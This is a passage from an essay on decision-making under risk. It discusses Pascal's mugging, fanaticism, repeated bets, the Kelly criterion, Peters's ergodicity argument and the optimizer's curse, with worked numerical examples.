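The difficulty can arise without infinite sums. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him far more later, eventually claiming that he will do so by magic. Suppose Pascal would trade the wallet for one extra day of happy life, and puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. If the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, handing over the wallet has an expected value of 100 days, so Pascal should hand it over if he maximises expected value. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can make up for it by promising more days.

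Pascal could reply that the bigger the promise, the less likely the mugger is to keep it. If the probability falls by at least half whenever the promised reward doubles, larger promises never have a higher expected value. This is a sensible way to treat strangers who make extravagant claims, but the probability has to fall this fast for promises of every size. It is hard to see what evidence could justify such precise pessimism, when a mugger needs only a few more words to promise 10¹⁰⁰ days than 10¹⁸. Pascal might also worry that paying one mugger would attract others, but neither reply helps when the odds are known.

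### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and its probability by 0.999, so the expected number of years rises almost tenfold. After 693 trades, the chance of getting any extra life has fallen to about one half. After 50,000 trades, it is below 1 in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

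Each trade looks good, but the whole series looks terrible. Beckstead and Thomas show that the same conflict arises under any way of ranking gambles, which must have at least one of three properties:

- *Recklessness* means that for any sure reward and any positive probability, however small, some finite reward is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure reward.
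- *Timidity* means that in some cases no increase in a reward, however large, can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity* means that some gamble *A* is better than *B*, and *B* is better than *C*, but *A* is not better than *C*.

The proof follows the devil's method, starting with any sure reward. Unless the ranking is timid, a large enough increase in the reward always compensates for a slight fall in its probability. Finitely many such steps can bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero. If the ranking is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original sure reward, so the ranking is reckless. The proof does not rely on expected value.

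Maximising expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Ordinary risk aversion does not prevent recklessness. Suppose a cautious person squares the probability of a prize before multiplying it by the prize's value, so that a chance of 1 in 1,000 counts as 1 in a million. They will still give up a sure reward for that chance if the prize is more than a million times as valuable.

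Of the options, Beckstead and Thomas discuss rejecting transitivity the least. A person who rejects it can find each of the devil's tickets better than the one before and still prefer the first to the last. But that person would make all 50,000 trades and then pay the devil to undo them, and the devil could offer the same trades again.

Timid people face a different problem. Suppose a raffle will save 1,000 lives if a particular ticket wins, which has probability 0.1. Under a new design, a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. It is hard to object to this change. The next design saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails, and each later design again saves ten times as many lives when it works and one fewer when it fails. The thousandth design saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody. If the original raffle is at least as good as this last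 design, as a timid view may imply, then at least one of the new designs was no better than the one before it.

A person who puts an upper limit on value must also consider things that seem irrelevant to the choice, because how much good an act does then depends on how close the universe already is to the limit. Relieving the poverty of hundreds of millions of people could be almost worthless because life had gone very well in distant galaxies long ago. The limit also encourages some long shots. Suppose historians in a utopia are almost certain that the past was as happy as the present. If they are right, the world is already near the limit and further benefits hardly matter. An act that helps a few people only if a far-fetched conspiracy theory about a miserable past is true could therefore be better than one that helps everyone only if the theory is false.

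Recklessness also has drawbacks. In a St. Petersburg game whose prizes are years of happy life, a reckless player would trade any number of years they won for another play, because the game is better than any finite prize. They therefore know before the first toss that they will want to exchange the result. Beckstead and Thomas show that one can construct such a game for any reckless ranking that is transitive and never puts a gamble below another that does no better in any possible case. Reckless people must also prefer any chance of eternal happy life, however small, to any finite number of happy years, since they prefer the same chance of a long enough finite life.

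### The case for long shots

The dispute has practical consequences in ethics. If the future could contain an astronomical number of good lives, maximising expected value may favour raising the chance of that future by 10⁻³⁰ over helping many people alive today for certain. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson describes a donor who can spend 2,000 dollars on bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson accepts that choosing the research seems absurd, but argues that the alternatives to accepting that choice are worse.

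He begins by questioning the intuition, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are a good reason not to rely on the feeling that a tiny chance amounts to nothing. They don't remove the problem of the player who would exchange any result for another game, because it doesn't depend on how a small probability feels.

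Wilkinson's positive arguments do not assume expected value. One is a version of the devil's tickets, with lives instead of years, and he concedes that a critic might deny that a bigger prize can always make up for a slightly smaller chance. He puts more weight on the principle that multiplying all the payoffs of two gambles by the same number should not change which is better. The utility function *x*/(*x* + 1,000,000) violates this principle. It ranks a 90% chance of saving two lives above saving one for certain, but ranks a 90% chance of saving two billion below saving one billion for certain.

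People often break this rule with money, and with good reason, because a person's second million is less useful than the first. Wilkinson's argument is stronger for lives, since the billionth person saved benefits as much as the first. Anyone who rejects it has to explain why the size of the numbers should matter when each life counts equally.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once and make too few decisions for such long shots to succeed. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when a person is choosing for their own benefit. But he replies that ethics is concerned with how the whole world goes, which depends on many people's choices, so even very unlikely gambles will succeed if enough people take them. If ten billion people each took a million gambles with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, the chance that even one would succeed would be about 1 in 10⁸⁴. Wilkinson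 thinks it plausible that the universe contains infinitely many decision-makers, in which case some of them would succeed. If it contains only a few billion, almost certainly all of them would fail, having given up the lives they could have saved.

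## Repeated bets and the long-run average

The usual answer to someone reluctant to take the 9,000-dollar bet is that luck averages out over many plays. How far this long-run defence works depends on a theorem, the law of large numbers.

The law of large numbers applies to a series of independent bets, each with expected value μ. As the number of bets grows, the probability that the average result per bet differs from μ by more than any fixed margin, however small, shrinks towards zero. The bets need not be identical, but they should be roughly independent and similar in size. If someone makes a thousand 10-dollar bets and stakes a house on one more, the total result depends almost entirely on the house bet. The player also needs enough money to keep betting until the average gets close to μ.

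*Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* explains that philosophers usually make the long-run argument about a person who repeatedly faces the same decision, with the same options, outcomes, probabilities and utilities. A lifetime of small purchases and small risks comes fairly close to that, unlike the choice of a career.

### How long the long run is

If one play has expected value μ and standard deviation σ, the total of *n* independent plays has expected value *n*μ and standard deviation σ√*n*. Dividing the total by *n* gives the average per play, which has standard deviation σ/√*n*. The average therefore becomes more predictable as *n* grows, even though the total varies more in dollars. If μ is positive, the total is still likely to be positive after enough plays, because its expected value grows faster than its standard deviation.

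For the 9,000-dollar bet, the expected gain per play (μ) is 0.99 dollars and the standard deviation (σ) is about 285 dollars. The expected total equals its standard deviation only when the number of plays, *n*, reaches (σ/μ)², or about 83,000. At one bet a day, that takes 227 years.

| Plays | Expected total (dollars) | Standard deviation (dollars) | Chance of being behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 285 | 0.1% |
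| 900 | 891 | 8,543 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 28,478 | 30% |
| 83,000 | 82,170 | 82,044 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 284,779 | 0.03% |

At first, repeating the bet makes the player more likely to lose money overall. Up to the 900th play, a single loss wipes out everything the player has won, and the chance of at least one loss rises with each play. Someone who plays 900 times, hoping to get the long-run average, will more likely than not lose money. The last row shows the insurer with a million separate boats, for whom the average is a good guide.

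### Staying in the game

The table assumes that the player can always pay. If the player instead starts with 9,000 dollars, cannot borrow, and has to stop once they can no longer cover the stake, any loss in the first 900 plays ends the series. The chance of having to stop that early is therefore also 59%. Each bet still has an expected value of 99 cents, but most of these players have to stop before they can win back their loss.

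In the simplest form of the gambler's ruin problem, a player bets 1 dollar on each toss of a coin that comes up heads with probability 0.6, winning a dollar on heads and losing it on tails. A player who starts with *k* dollars and never chooses to stop goes broke with probability (0.4/0.6)ᵏ. This probability is 67% with 1 dollar, 13% with 5 dollars and 1.7% with 10. With a fair coin and an opponent with unlimited money, the player is certain to go broke eventually, however much they start with.

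A similar formula covers other bets. If *x* is the result of one play and *r* is the positive number for which the average of e^(−*rx*) equals 1, the chance of ever losing *w* dollars or more, net of winnings, is at most e^(−*rw*). For the 9,000-dollar bet, *r* is about 0.0000228. To keep the chance of ever having to stop below 1%, a player needs roughly 210,000 dollars, a large reserve for an average gain of 99 cents a play.

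Snow (1985), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, used this kind of reasoning to justify expected utility. He objected that the usual axioms rest on unverifiable assumptions about a person's subjective attitudes to wealth. He assumed only that the decision-maker wants an upper limit on the probability of ruin, and concluded that any increasing utility function with an upper bound can be used over a suitable range. Someone who accepts a bet only if the average of e^(−*rx*) is at most 1 keeps the probability of ruin under a fixed limit, and also behaves exactly like a person who maximises the expected value of the utility function −e^(−*rx*).

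### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues over lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One colleague declined because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but added that he would gladly take a hundred such bets.

A hundred tosses have an expected total of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500. The player loses money overall only with 33 wins or fewer. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of that at 1 in 2,300 and quotes Daniel Kahneman's opinion that "no sane person would reject" the hundred bets.

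Samuelson thought his colleague had committed what he called the fallacy of large numbers. A hundred bets make a loss very unlikely, but they also raise the largest possible loss from 100 dollars to 10,000. A person who maximises expected utility has to weigh that loss along with the other outcomes, not just the probability of coming out ahead. Samuelson used the St. Petersburg game as a warning. Whatever price a player pays per game, the probability of being ahead approaches 1 as they play more games, though at 25 dollars a game it takes tens of millions of games to get close.

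His proof is short. Accepting two tosses amounts to accepting one, which the colleague does not want, and then a second, which he does not want either. The same step leads from two tosses to three and so on up to a hundred. Buchak objected that this ignores the future, since a person might accept an unattractive first bet because of the bets that come after it. Stefánsson avoids the objection by starting from the other end:

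1. Suppose the colleague has played 99 times. He is now somewhere between 9,900 dollars poorer and 19,800 dollars richer than at the start.
2. If he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth in that range, he would rather not add the hundredth bet, however the first 99 turned out. He should therefore prefer a package of 99 bets to a package of 100.
3. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 bets to 99, 97 to 98, and eventually no bets to one.
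4. If his preferences are transitive, he should prefer no bets to 100.

The argument depends on the condition in the second step. Samuelson thought it realistic for a well-paid professor, whose attitude to a 100-dollar loss would hardly change if he had paid off a little more or less of his mortgage. But he warned in a footnote against applying the theorem too broadly. If the single bet becomes acceptable at higher levels of wealth, and losses at lower levels are not infinitely bad, a long series may well be worth taking.

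Samuelson also suggested that the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets, each risking 1 dollar to win 2. Together these have an expected gain of 50 dollars, a standard deviation of 15 and a largest possible loss of 100, with the same small chance of an overall loss as the larger bets. Insurance works in the same way. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles the most it can lose. If it also doubles the number of its owners, the most that each owner can lose stays the same and the chance of losing it falls. In Samuelson's view, the safety comes from dividing risks among more people, not from adding more risks.

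### Is the single bet so bad?

Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting a long run of good bets is consistent with maximising expected utility. The condition in Samuelson's theorem is very restrictive. According to Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, Ross showed that only people with one of two kinds of utility function reject the same bets at every level of wealth. One is a straight line, with which a person never rejects a favourable bet. The other is the exponential function −e^(−*ax*), where a larger *a* means more caution.

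With exponential utility, the average of e^(−*ax*) over a hundred independent bets is the hundredth power of the average over one bet. If the average for one bet is above 1, the person refuses both the one and the hundred. Refusing Samuelson's bet requires an *a* of at least 0.0048 per dollar. But a person that cautious would also refuse a toss that loses 150 dollars on tails, however much it pays on heads. Few people are that cautious, so few satisfy Samuelson's condition at every conceivable level of wealth. The colleague only had to satisfy it over a range of about 30,000 dollars, which is less extreme but still demanding.

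Hammarlid compares two rates to describe the general case. The probability of an overall loss falls exponentially as the number of good bets grows. If the utility of large losses worsens more slowly than this probability falls, someone who refuses each bet alone will still accept a long enough series, but if it worsens faster, they will refuse a series of any length.

Some standard utility functions still do not support the colleague's position. In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) studied people who become more willing to risk a given sum as they grow richer, which economists generally consider realistic. He found that they often need more wealth to accept several bets than to accept one. With the utility function −1/*w*, where *w* is wealth, a person accepts one of Samuelson's bets with 401 dollars but needs 1,103 dollars to accept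 eleven. Much of that increase arises because eleven losses would cost 1,100 dollars and this utility function makes losing everything infinitely bad.

The wealth thresholds are also tiny. Whelan notes that consumer prices have risen about tenfold since 1960, so Samuelson was offering roughly 2,000 dollars against 1,000 in today's money. Even so, a professor with this utility function would have taken the single bet. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, any wealth above 200 dollars at the time would have been enough to accept it. The diminishing usefulness of money hardly explains why the colleague refused.

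His answer to Samuelson suggests a simpler explanation: losses hurt him more than gains pleased him. Suppose he weighs each dollar lost as heavily as 2.5 dollars gained. One bet is then worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, and he refuses. Two bets give him a gain of 400 dollars with probability ¼, a gain of 100 with probability ½ and a loss of 200 with probability ¼. They are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, and he accepts. (The real colleague said he would refuse two bets as well, which requires a weight above 3.) These choices are consistent if he keeps measuring gains and losses from his wealth before the first toss. He would then refuse the single bet only near that starting wealth and accept it once he was a few hundred dollars up, so Samuelson's condition fails.

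But if he moves the line after every toss and judges each new bet by itself, he refuses all hundred. Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, call this habit myopic loss aversion. They found that many people who declined multiple plays of a gamble would accept them after seeing the distribution of the total results. Workers also put more of their pension savings into shares when they saw long-term returns than when they saw one-year returns. *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997) reports an investment experiment in which people who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money.

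Many people underestimate how far repeated bets average out until they are shown the distribution of outcomes, though others overestimate it. In *Investment decisions and time horizon*, business graduate students who judged gambles played 1, 5 or 50 times made systematic mistakes about the range of outcomes. They knew that the standard deviation rises with the number of plays, but their perception of risk followed the probability of a loss instead.

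Anyone who finds the hundred bets clearly attractive and accepts Samuelson's proof must reject another assumption. Stefánsson explains that Benartzi and Thaler, among others, conclude that refusing the single bet is the mistake. For instance, a person considering a two-year warranty for one laptop might ask whether they would buy warranties for a hundred laptops. They probably would not, since the hundred warranties would almost certainly cost more than the repairs. Lola Lopes and Matthew Rabin instead blame expected utility theory, and Rabin calls its implications here "ludicrous".

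Stefánsson himself questions the second step of the proof, which assumes that a person who would decline a further bet whatever the results of the earlier ones must also prefer the package without it. Someone who cares about the spread of possible outcomes from the whole package can reject this assumption, because a bet that looks bad after every particular result may still make an overall loss less likely. On this view, the colleague can keep both his preferences, but only by giving up a principle that expected utility theory requires.

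### Bets that compound

So far the stake has stayed the same from one play to the next. But an investment's gain or loss is usually a percentage of whatever the investor has at the time. The results then multiply, so the law of large numbers no longer applies to wealth in the same way.

Suppose an investor bets all their money on a fair coin toss every round. Heads raises the sum by 50%, and tails cuts it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. An investor who gets equal numbers of each therefore loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

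After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 13,150 dollars and median wealth is 52 cents. An investor needs at least 56 heads to end with more than they started with, and about 86% of investors get fewer. The average is high because a few very lucky investors become enormously rich. Playing longer makes a loss more likely, because the share of heads tends towards one half by the law of large numbers, and an investor who gets half heads loses money.

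Maximising expected value leads to even more drastic choices when the player sets the stake. If the earlier coin, which lands heads 60% of the time, pays even money, a player who stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth gains or loses that amount. Each toss multiplies their expected wealth by 0.6(1 + *f*) + 0.4(1 − *f*) = 1 + 0.2*f*. This is largest when *f* is 1, so a player who maximises expected money stakes everything every time. Their expected wealth grows by 20% a toss, but after ten tosses they have 1,024 times their starting money with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and otherwise they have nothing.

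### The Kelly criterion

In the 1950s John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. After *n* tosses with *H* heads and *T* tails, a player who always stakes the fraction *f* has multiplied their wealth by (1 + *f*)ᴴ(1 − *f*)ᵀ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. In the long run, about 60% of the tosses are heads, so the logarithm of wealth grows by about

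*g*(*f*) = 0.6 log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 log(1 − *f*)

per toss. The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero:

0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2.

The player should therefore stake 20% of their wealth on heads at each toss. For an even-money bet with a winning chance of *p*, the fraction to stake is 2*p* − 1. At *f* = 0.2, *g* is 0.0201, which means growth of about 2% a toss.

*Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2016) calculates the results of this strategy for a player who starts with 25 dollars and tosses the coin 300 times. The other rows below show the results of staking more or less.

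| Share staked | Growth of expected wealth per toss | Typical growth per toss | Expected wealth after 300 tosses (dollars) | Median wealth after 300 tosses (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.9% | 495 | 346 |
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | 9,506 | 2,279 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 3.2 million | 10,504 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | 266 billion | 12 |
| 100% | 20% | −100% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 0 |

In the table, expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but median wealth peaks at the Kelly stake and then falls sharply. At stakes above about 39%, the typical player loses money even though the coin favours them. Even at a 20% stake the mean is misleading, because about half of it comes from games with 208 heads or more, and only about one game in 2,000 has that many.

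The same method applies to the 9,000-dollar bet. If the player can scale the bet up or down at the same odds, their wealth grows fastest when they risk 9.9% of it. Risking 9,000 dollars is therefore right for someone with about 91,000 dollars, but their wealth would take around 123,000 plays to double. For the coin that adds 50% or takes away 40%, the best stake is a quarter of one's wealth per round, which turns a typical loss of 5% into a typical gain of about 0.6%.

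Maximising *g* is the same as maximising expected logarithmic utility, so Kelly's gambler behaves exactly like Bernoulli's. But Kelly used the logarithm because it adds up from bet to bet, not because he thought the thousandth dollar gives less pleasure than the first. A gambler who maximises its average will almost certainly overtake one who follows an essentially different strategy, if both play long enough.

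Latané (1957), in *Rational Decision Making in Portfolio Management*, reached a similar rule for investors. Investors want to end up with as much money as possible, but nobody knows in advance which portfolio will achieve this, so they need a substitute goal they can act on. Latané considered maximising expected value and choosing the portfolio with the best worst case, but proposed maximising the probability of ending up with more than any other specified strategy would have given. He argued that this is rational when the investor makes the same choice every year and reinvests all returns. The investor does this by picking the portfolio with the highest geometric mean return, the growth factor that Kelly's formula maximises.

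After ten tosses of the biased coin, a player who stakes 20% each time has a 62% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 40%. After 300 tosses, the chance is 97%. In the remaining 3% of cases, however, the player who stakes 40% may be ahead by billions.

### Growth is not everyone's goal

In his 1963 paper, Samuelson also attacked the rule of choosing whichever option is more likely to leave a person better off. Anyone who followed it would accept a bet that wins a million dollars with probability 0.51 and loses a million with probability 0.49. The rule can also produce circular preferences. Suppose *X* offers a small gain with probability just over ½ and otherwise a large loss, *Y* is doing nothing, and *Z* offers a small loss with probability just over ½ and otherwise a large gain. The rule prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, but it also prefers *Z* to *X*, because *X* does better only when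 it yields its small gain and *Z* yields its small loss, which happens little more than a quarter of the time.

Latané avoids the worst of this by considering only repeated, compounding choices, since over many rounds the strategy with the highest geometric mean beats each of the others. This restriction does not answer a later objection from Samuelson and Robert Merton. Hammarlid reports that they applied the phrase "fallacy of large numbers" to the argument for growth as well, because in practice the number of bets is always finite. After any finite number of bets, the Kelly player is only probably ahead, and how much that matters depends on what the player wants.

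The best stake depends on the player's utility function, however many tosses remain. A player with the utility function −1/*w* should stake about 10% of their wealth on each toss of the 60% coin, whether they have one toss left or a million. They know that a Kelly player will almost certainly end up richer in a long game, but they prefer the milder losses along the way, including in the rare games that go badly. At the other extreme, a player who values every dollar equally should stake everything on each toss. They give up nothing by their own standard, even though they will go broke within ten tosses 99.4% of the time.

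I think most people would find that last player harder to understand than the first two, and a defender of Kelly can reasonably ask who has such preferences. But that defence relies on what people want. The growth rate by itself doesn't show that 20% is right and 10% is wrong.

Staking less also protects a player who has overestimated the chance of heads. If the true chance is 55% rather than 60%, the best stake falls to 10%, and a player who stakes 20% has a typical growth rate of almost exactly zero. Staking less than 10% would give up only part of the growth.

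### An experiment with a biased coin

Haghani and Dewey studied how people bet when given a favourable coin. They gave 61 subjects, mostly economics and finance students and young professionals at financial firms, 25 dollars each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin, enough time for about 300 tosses. The instructions stated in bold that the coin would land heads with probability 60%. Subjects could stake any part of their money on heads or tails, and they received a cheque for their final balance. The experimenters had capped the payout at 250 dollars but revealed the cap only when a subject placed a bet that could reach it.

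According to the experimenters' simulations, about 95% of subjects would have reached the cap if they had staked a constant 10%, 15% or 20% of their money on heads on each flip. Only 21% did, counting anyone who finished with at least 200 dollars. Another 28% went bust, finishing with less than 2 dollars, and a third of all subjects ended with less than they started with. The average payout was 91 dollars, whereas a sensible constant stake would have paid an average of just under 240.

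Heads came up in 59.6% of the 7,253 tosses, so the coin doesn't explain the poor results. The subjects' mean stake, 15% of their money, wasn't too high, but they bet very little at some times and far too much at others. Some raised their stakes after losing, and 18 staked everything on a single toss. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. Perhaps some doubted the stated odds. But the 13 subjects who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so just after a run of heads, as if they thought tails was due, and three quarters of those who answered a question about it believed that the coin favoured heads.

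Only five subjects had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them still did poorly. The experiment is an imperfect test of the criterion, because a cap on the payout means that growing as fast as possible is no longer the aim, and because a subject with savings at home has less reason to protect 25 dollars than one who owns nothing else. Haghani and Dewey acknowledge both points. Neither point justifies betting on tails, or risking everything on one toss when a steady 10% stake would almost certainly have brought in 250 dollars. The subjects' mistakes had little to do with maximising expected value, but they show that people who have an edge, know it and have hundreds of chances to use it can still go broke too soon to benefit from the long-run average.

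### Averages over time and averages over outcomes

The physicist Ole Peters thinks that economists have misunderstood such problems since the 17th century. His paper *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019) starts from a distinction in physics between a quantity's average over all its possible outcomes at one moment and its average over time in a single case. If the two averages agree, the quantity is ergodic.

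Morton's imaginary duplicates, who each toss a coin once and gain 50 dollars on average, illustrate the first kind of average. When a person takes the same fixed bet repeatedly, the second kind agrees with it, since one player tossing many times also gains about 50 dollars per toss. The two averages differ for the coin that adds 50% or takes away 40%. The pooled wealth of a vast crowd of duplicates grows by 5% a round, while nearly every individual among them, followed for long enough, loses about 5% a round. Peters argues that the average over outcomes is irrelevant to a person because they live through only one of these histories and cannot collect their duplicates' winnings. On his view, they should maximise the growth rate of their own wealth over time.

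For fixed bets, maximising the long-run growth of wealth means maximising expected money. For compounding bets, it means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, as Kelly did. Peters accepts Bernoulli's logarithmic formula but rejects his reason for it. On Peters's account, people avoid bets that would shrink their wealth over time, and this explanation requires no assumption about how much they enjoy money.

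*Meetup notes Ole Peters on ergodicity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that expected utility theory already allowed any utility function, including the logarithm, so taking the logarithm before averaging adds nothing new. Taking the logarithm also does not remove the old paradoxes, since the St. Petersburg problem returns once the prizes grow fast enough. Peters could answer that his theory specifies which utility function to use, whereas expected utility theory leaves it open. That is a real difference, but it brings back Samuelson's objection, since a player with the utility function −1/*w* understands the growth rate and still prefers to stake 10%.

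Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied to Peters in 2020 on behalf of the economists. They objected that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. Its axioms concern how a person ranks gambles, including gambles they will face only once, and do not mention repetition or averages over time. Peters's criticism therefore applies to people who defend expected *money* by appeal to the long run, many of whom do overlook compounding. It has much less force against von Neumann and Morgenstern, who never relied on the long run.

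Peters's own approach is also least useful for single decisions. To calculate a growth rate for the 9,000-dollar bet, he has to assume that the player will repeat it, and he has to choose whether the stake stays fixed or grows with the player's wealth. With a fixed stake and unlimited credit, the time average is 99 cents a play and the player should accept. If the stake is a constant share of wealth, a player with 10,000 dollars risks 90% of their wealth each time and should refuse. Someone offered the bet only once has to decide which of these hypothetical series it belongs to, and cannot work that out from the odds and payouts.

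## Averages estimated from experience

Most decision-makers do not know the odds and have to estimate an option's expected value from past results. The obvious estimate is the average of those results. If the number of trials is fixed in advance, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that errors above and below the true value cancel out when the whole set of trials is repeated many times. A single estimate can still be badly wrong, and choosing between options based on such estimates introduces further errors.

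### Losses that have not happened yet

Suppose a player who does not know the odds watches 1,000 plays of the 9,000-dollar bet. If each play has an independent chance *p* of ending in a loss, the probability of no losses in *n* plays is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Here *p* is 0.001, so the player has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of seeing no losses.

| Losses in 1,000 plays | Probability | Average result per play (dollars) |
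|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | +10.00 |
| 1 | 37% | +0.99 |
| 2 | 18% | −8.02 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −17.03 or worse |

The average is either exactly right or wrong by at least 9 dollars. The player has to watch 2,995 plays for a 95% chance of seeing even one loss. The earlier bet, which risks 900,990 dollars at odds of 1 in 100,000, requires about 300,000 plays for the same chance, and a record of 1,000 plays of that bet contains no loss 99% of the time.

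A record with no losses doesn't even show that the bet is favourable. If the true chance of loss were 0.003, the bet would lose 17 dollars a play on average, but about 5% of 1,000-play records would still contain no losses.

Being risk-averse does not help a player who relies only on the record. If every play has paid 10 dollars, the results have zero variance and the worst of them is a gain of 10 dollars. A player who minimises variance, or who looks only at the worst result so far, will accept the bet as readily as one who maximises the average, because all three lack information about the loss.

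Someone who knows that a loss of 9,000 dollars is possible, but not how likely it is, can make a better estimate. If they start out treating every chance of loss from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then after *n* plays without a loss they should put the chance of a loss on the next play at 1/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. By this rule, the bet is worth taking only after about 900 plays without a loss, and after 1,000 its estimated value is 1.01 dollars instead of 10. This estimate is close to the true value of 99 cents partly by luck, since a player who began with a different opinion about the odds would get a different answer.

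### Learning the odds by sampling

People often rely on much shorter records than this. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half learned about the gambles only by clicking two buttons to draw sample outcomes, as often as they liked, before choosing one gamble to play for money. Each student faced three of six problems, so each percentage below comes from 25 people.

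| Gamble with the higher expected value (points) | Alternative (points) | Chose the first after reading | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.8 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 4 with probability 0.2 | 3 with probability 0.25 | 64% | 44% |
| −3 for certain | −32 with probability 0.1 | 64% | 28% |
| −3 for certain | −4 with probability 0.8 | 28% | 56% |
| 32 with probability 0.1 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
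| 32 with probability 0.025 | 3 with probability 0.25 | 64% | 12% |

In every problem, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than the students who read the odds. The difference was statistically significant in all but the second problem. The third problem is the closest to the 9,000-dollar bet, because it offers a good chance of losing nothing and a small chance of a large loss. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took that gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

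The samplers stopped early, after a median of 15 draws across both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than expected. In the third problem, all 12 students who had seen fewer 32-point losses than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. The students also seem to have remembered their later draws better, since the average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the choices, and those in the first half only 59%. A rare loss is unlikely to be among the latest few results, so even people who have seen one may give it too little weight.

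### The optimizer's curse

When someone compares several options, the highest estimate tends to be too high, because an option can rank first either by being good or by being overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate will on average get less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

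If the options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation *s*, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56*s* with two options, 0.85*s* with three and 1.54*s* with ten. For example, if a company compares ten projects that are each worth 100,000 dollars, and its errors have a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, the highest estimate will be about 131,000 dollars on average.

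Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, averages zero or more. The winner has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its error is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

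In the example of the ten projects, the mistake does not affect the choice, because all the projects are equally good, but it matters if the company pays 120,000 dollars for the winner. The bias shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces figures from a faulty simulation of three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The winner's estimate is too high by 0.54*s* on average, not 0.22*s*, although the person picks the best option 73% of the time. Errors shared by all the estimates cause less trouble. If a company overestimates the oil in a field, every plan for developing that field looks better, and none gains an advantage over the rest.

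Choosing the bet with the highest observed average makes unseen losses much more dangerous. Suppose there are ten versions of the 9,000-dollar bet, each with a 1-in-500 chance of loss, so each costs the player an average of about 8 dollars a play. If each version is tried 1,000 times, any one of them has a 14% chance of showing no loss, and there is a 77% chance that at least one of the ten shows none. In that case, a player who picks the highest average will choose a bet that seems to pay 10 dollars every time.

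### Correcting the winner's estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker knew beforehand. Suppose projects of a certain kind have true values with mean *m* and variance *τ*², and the estimate *V* of a particular project has an error variance of *s*². If both distributions are normal, the corrected estimate is

*m* + [*τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²)] × (*V* − *m*).

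The fraction in brackets is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one, so the correction moves noisy estimates further towards the usual value. The corrected estimate is the average true value of all projects for which the company would have seen the same evidence. A company that picks the project with the highest corrected estimate will therefore not be disappointed on average, provided that the assumptions about *m* and *τ* are right.

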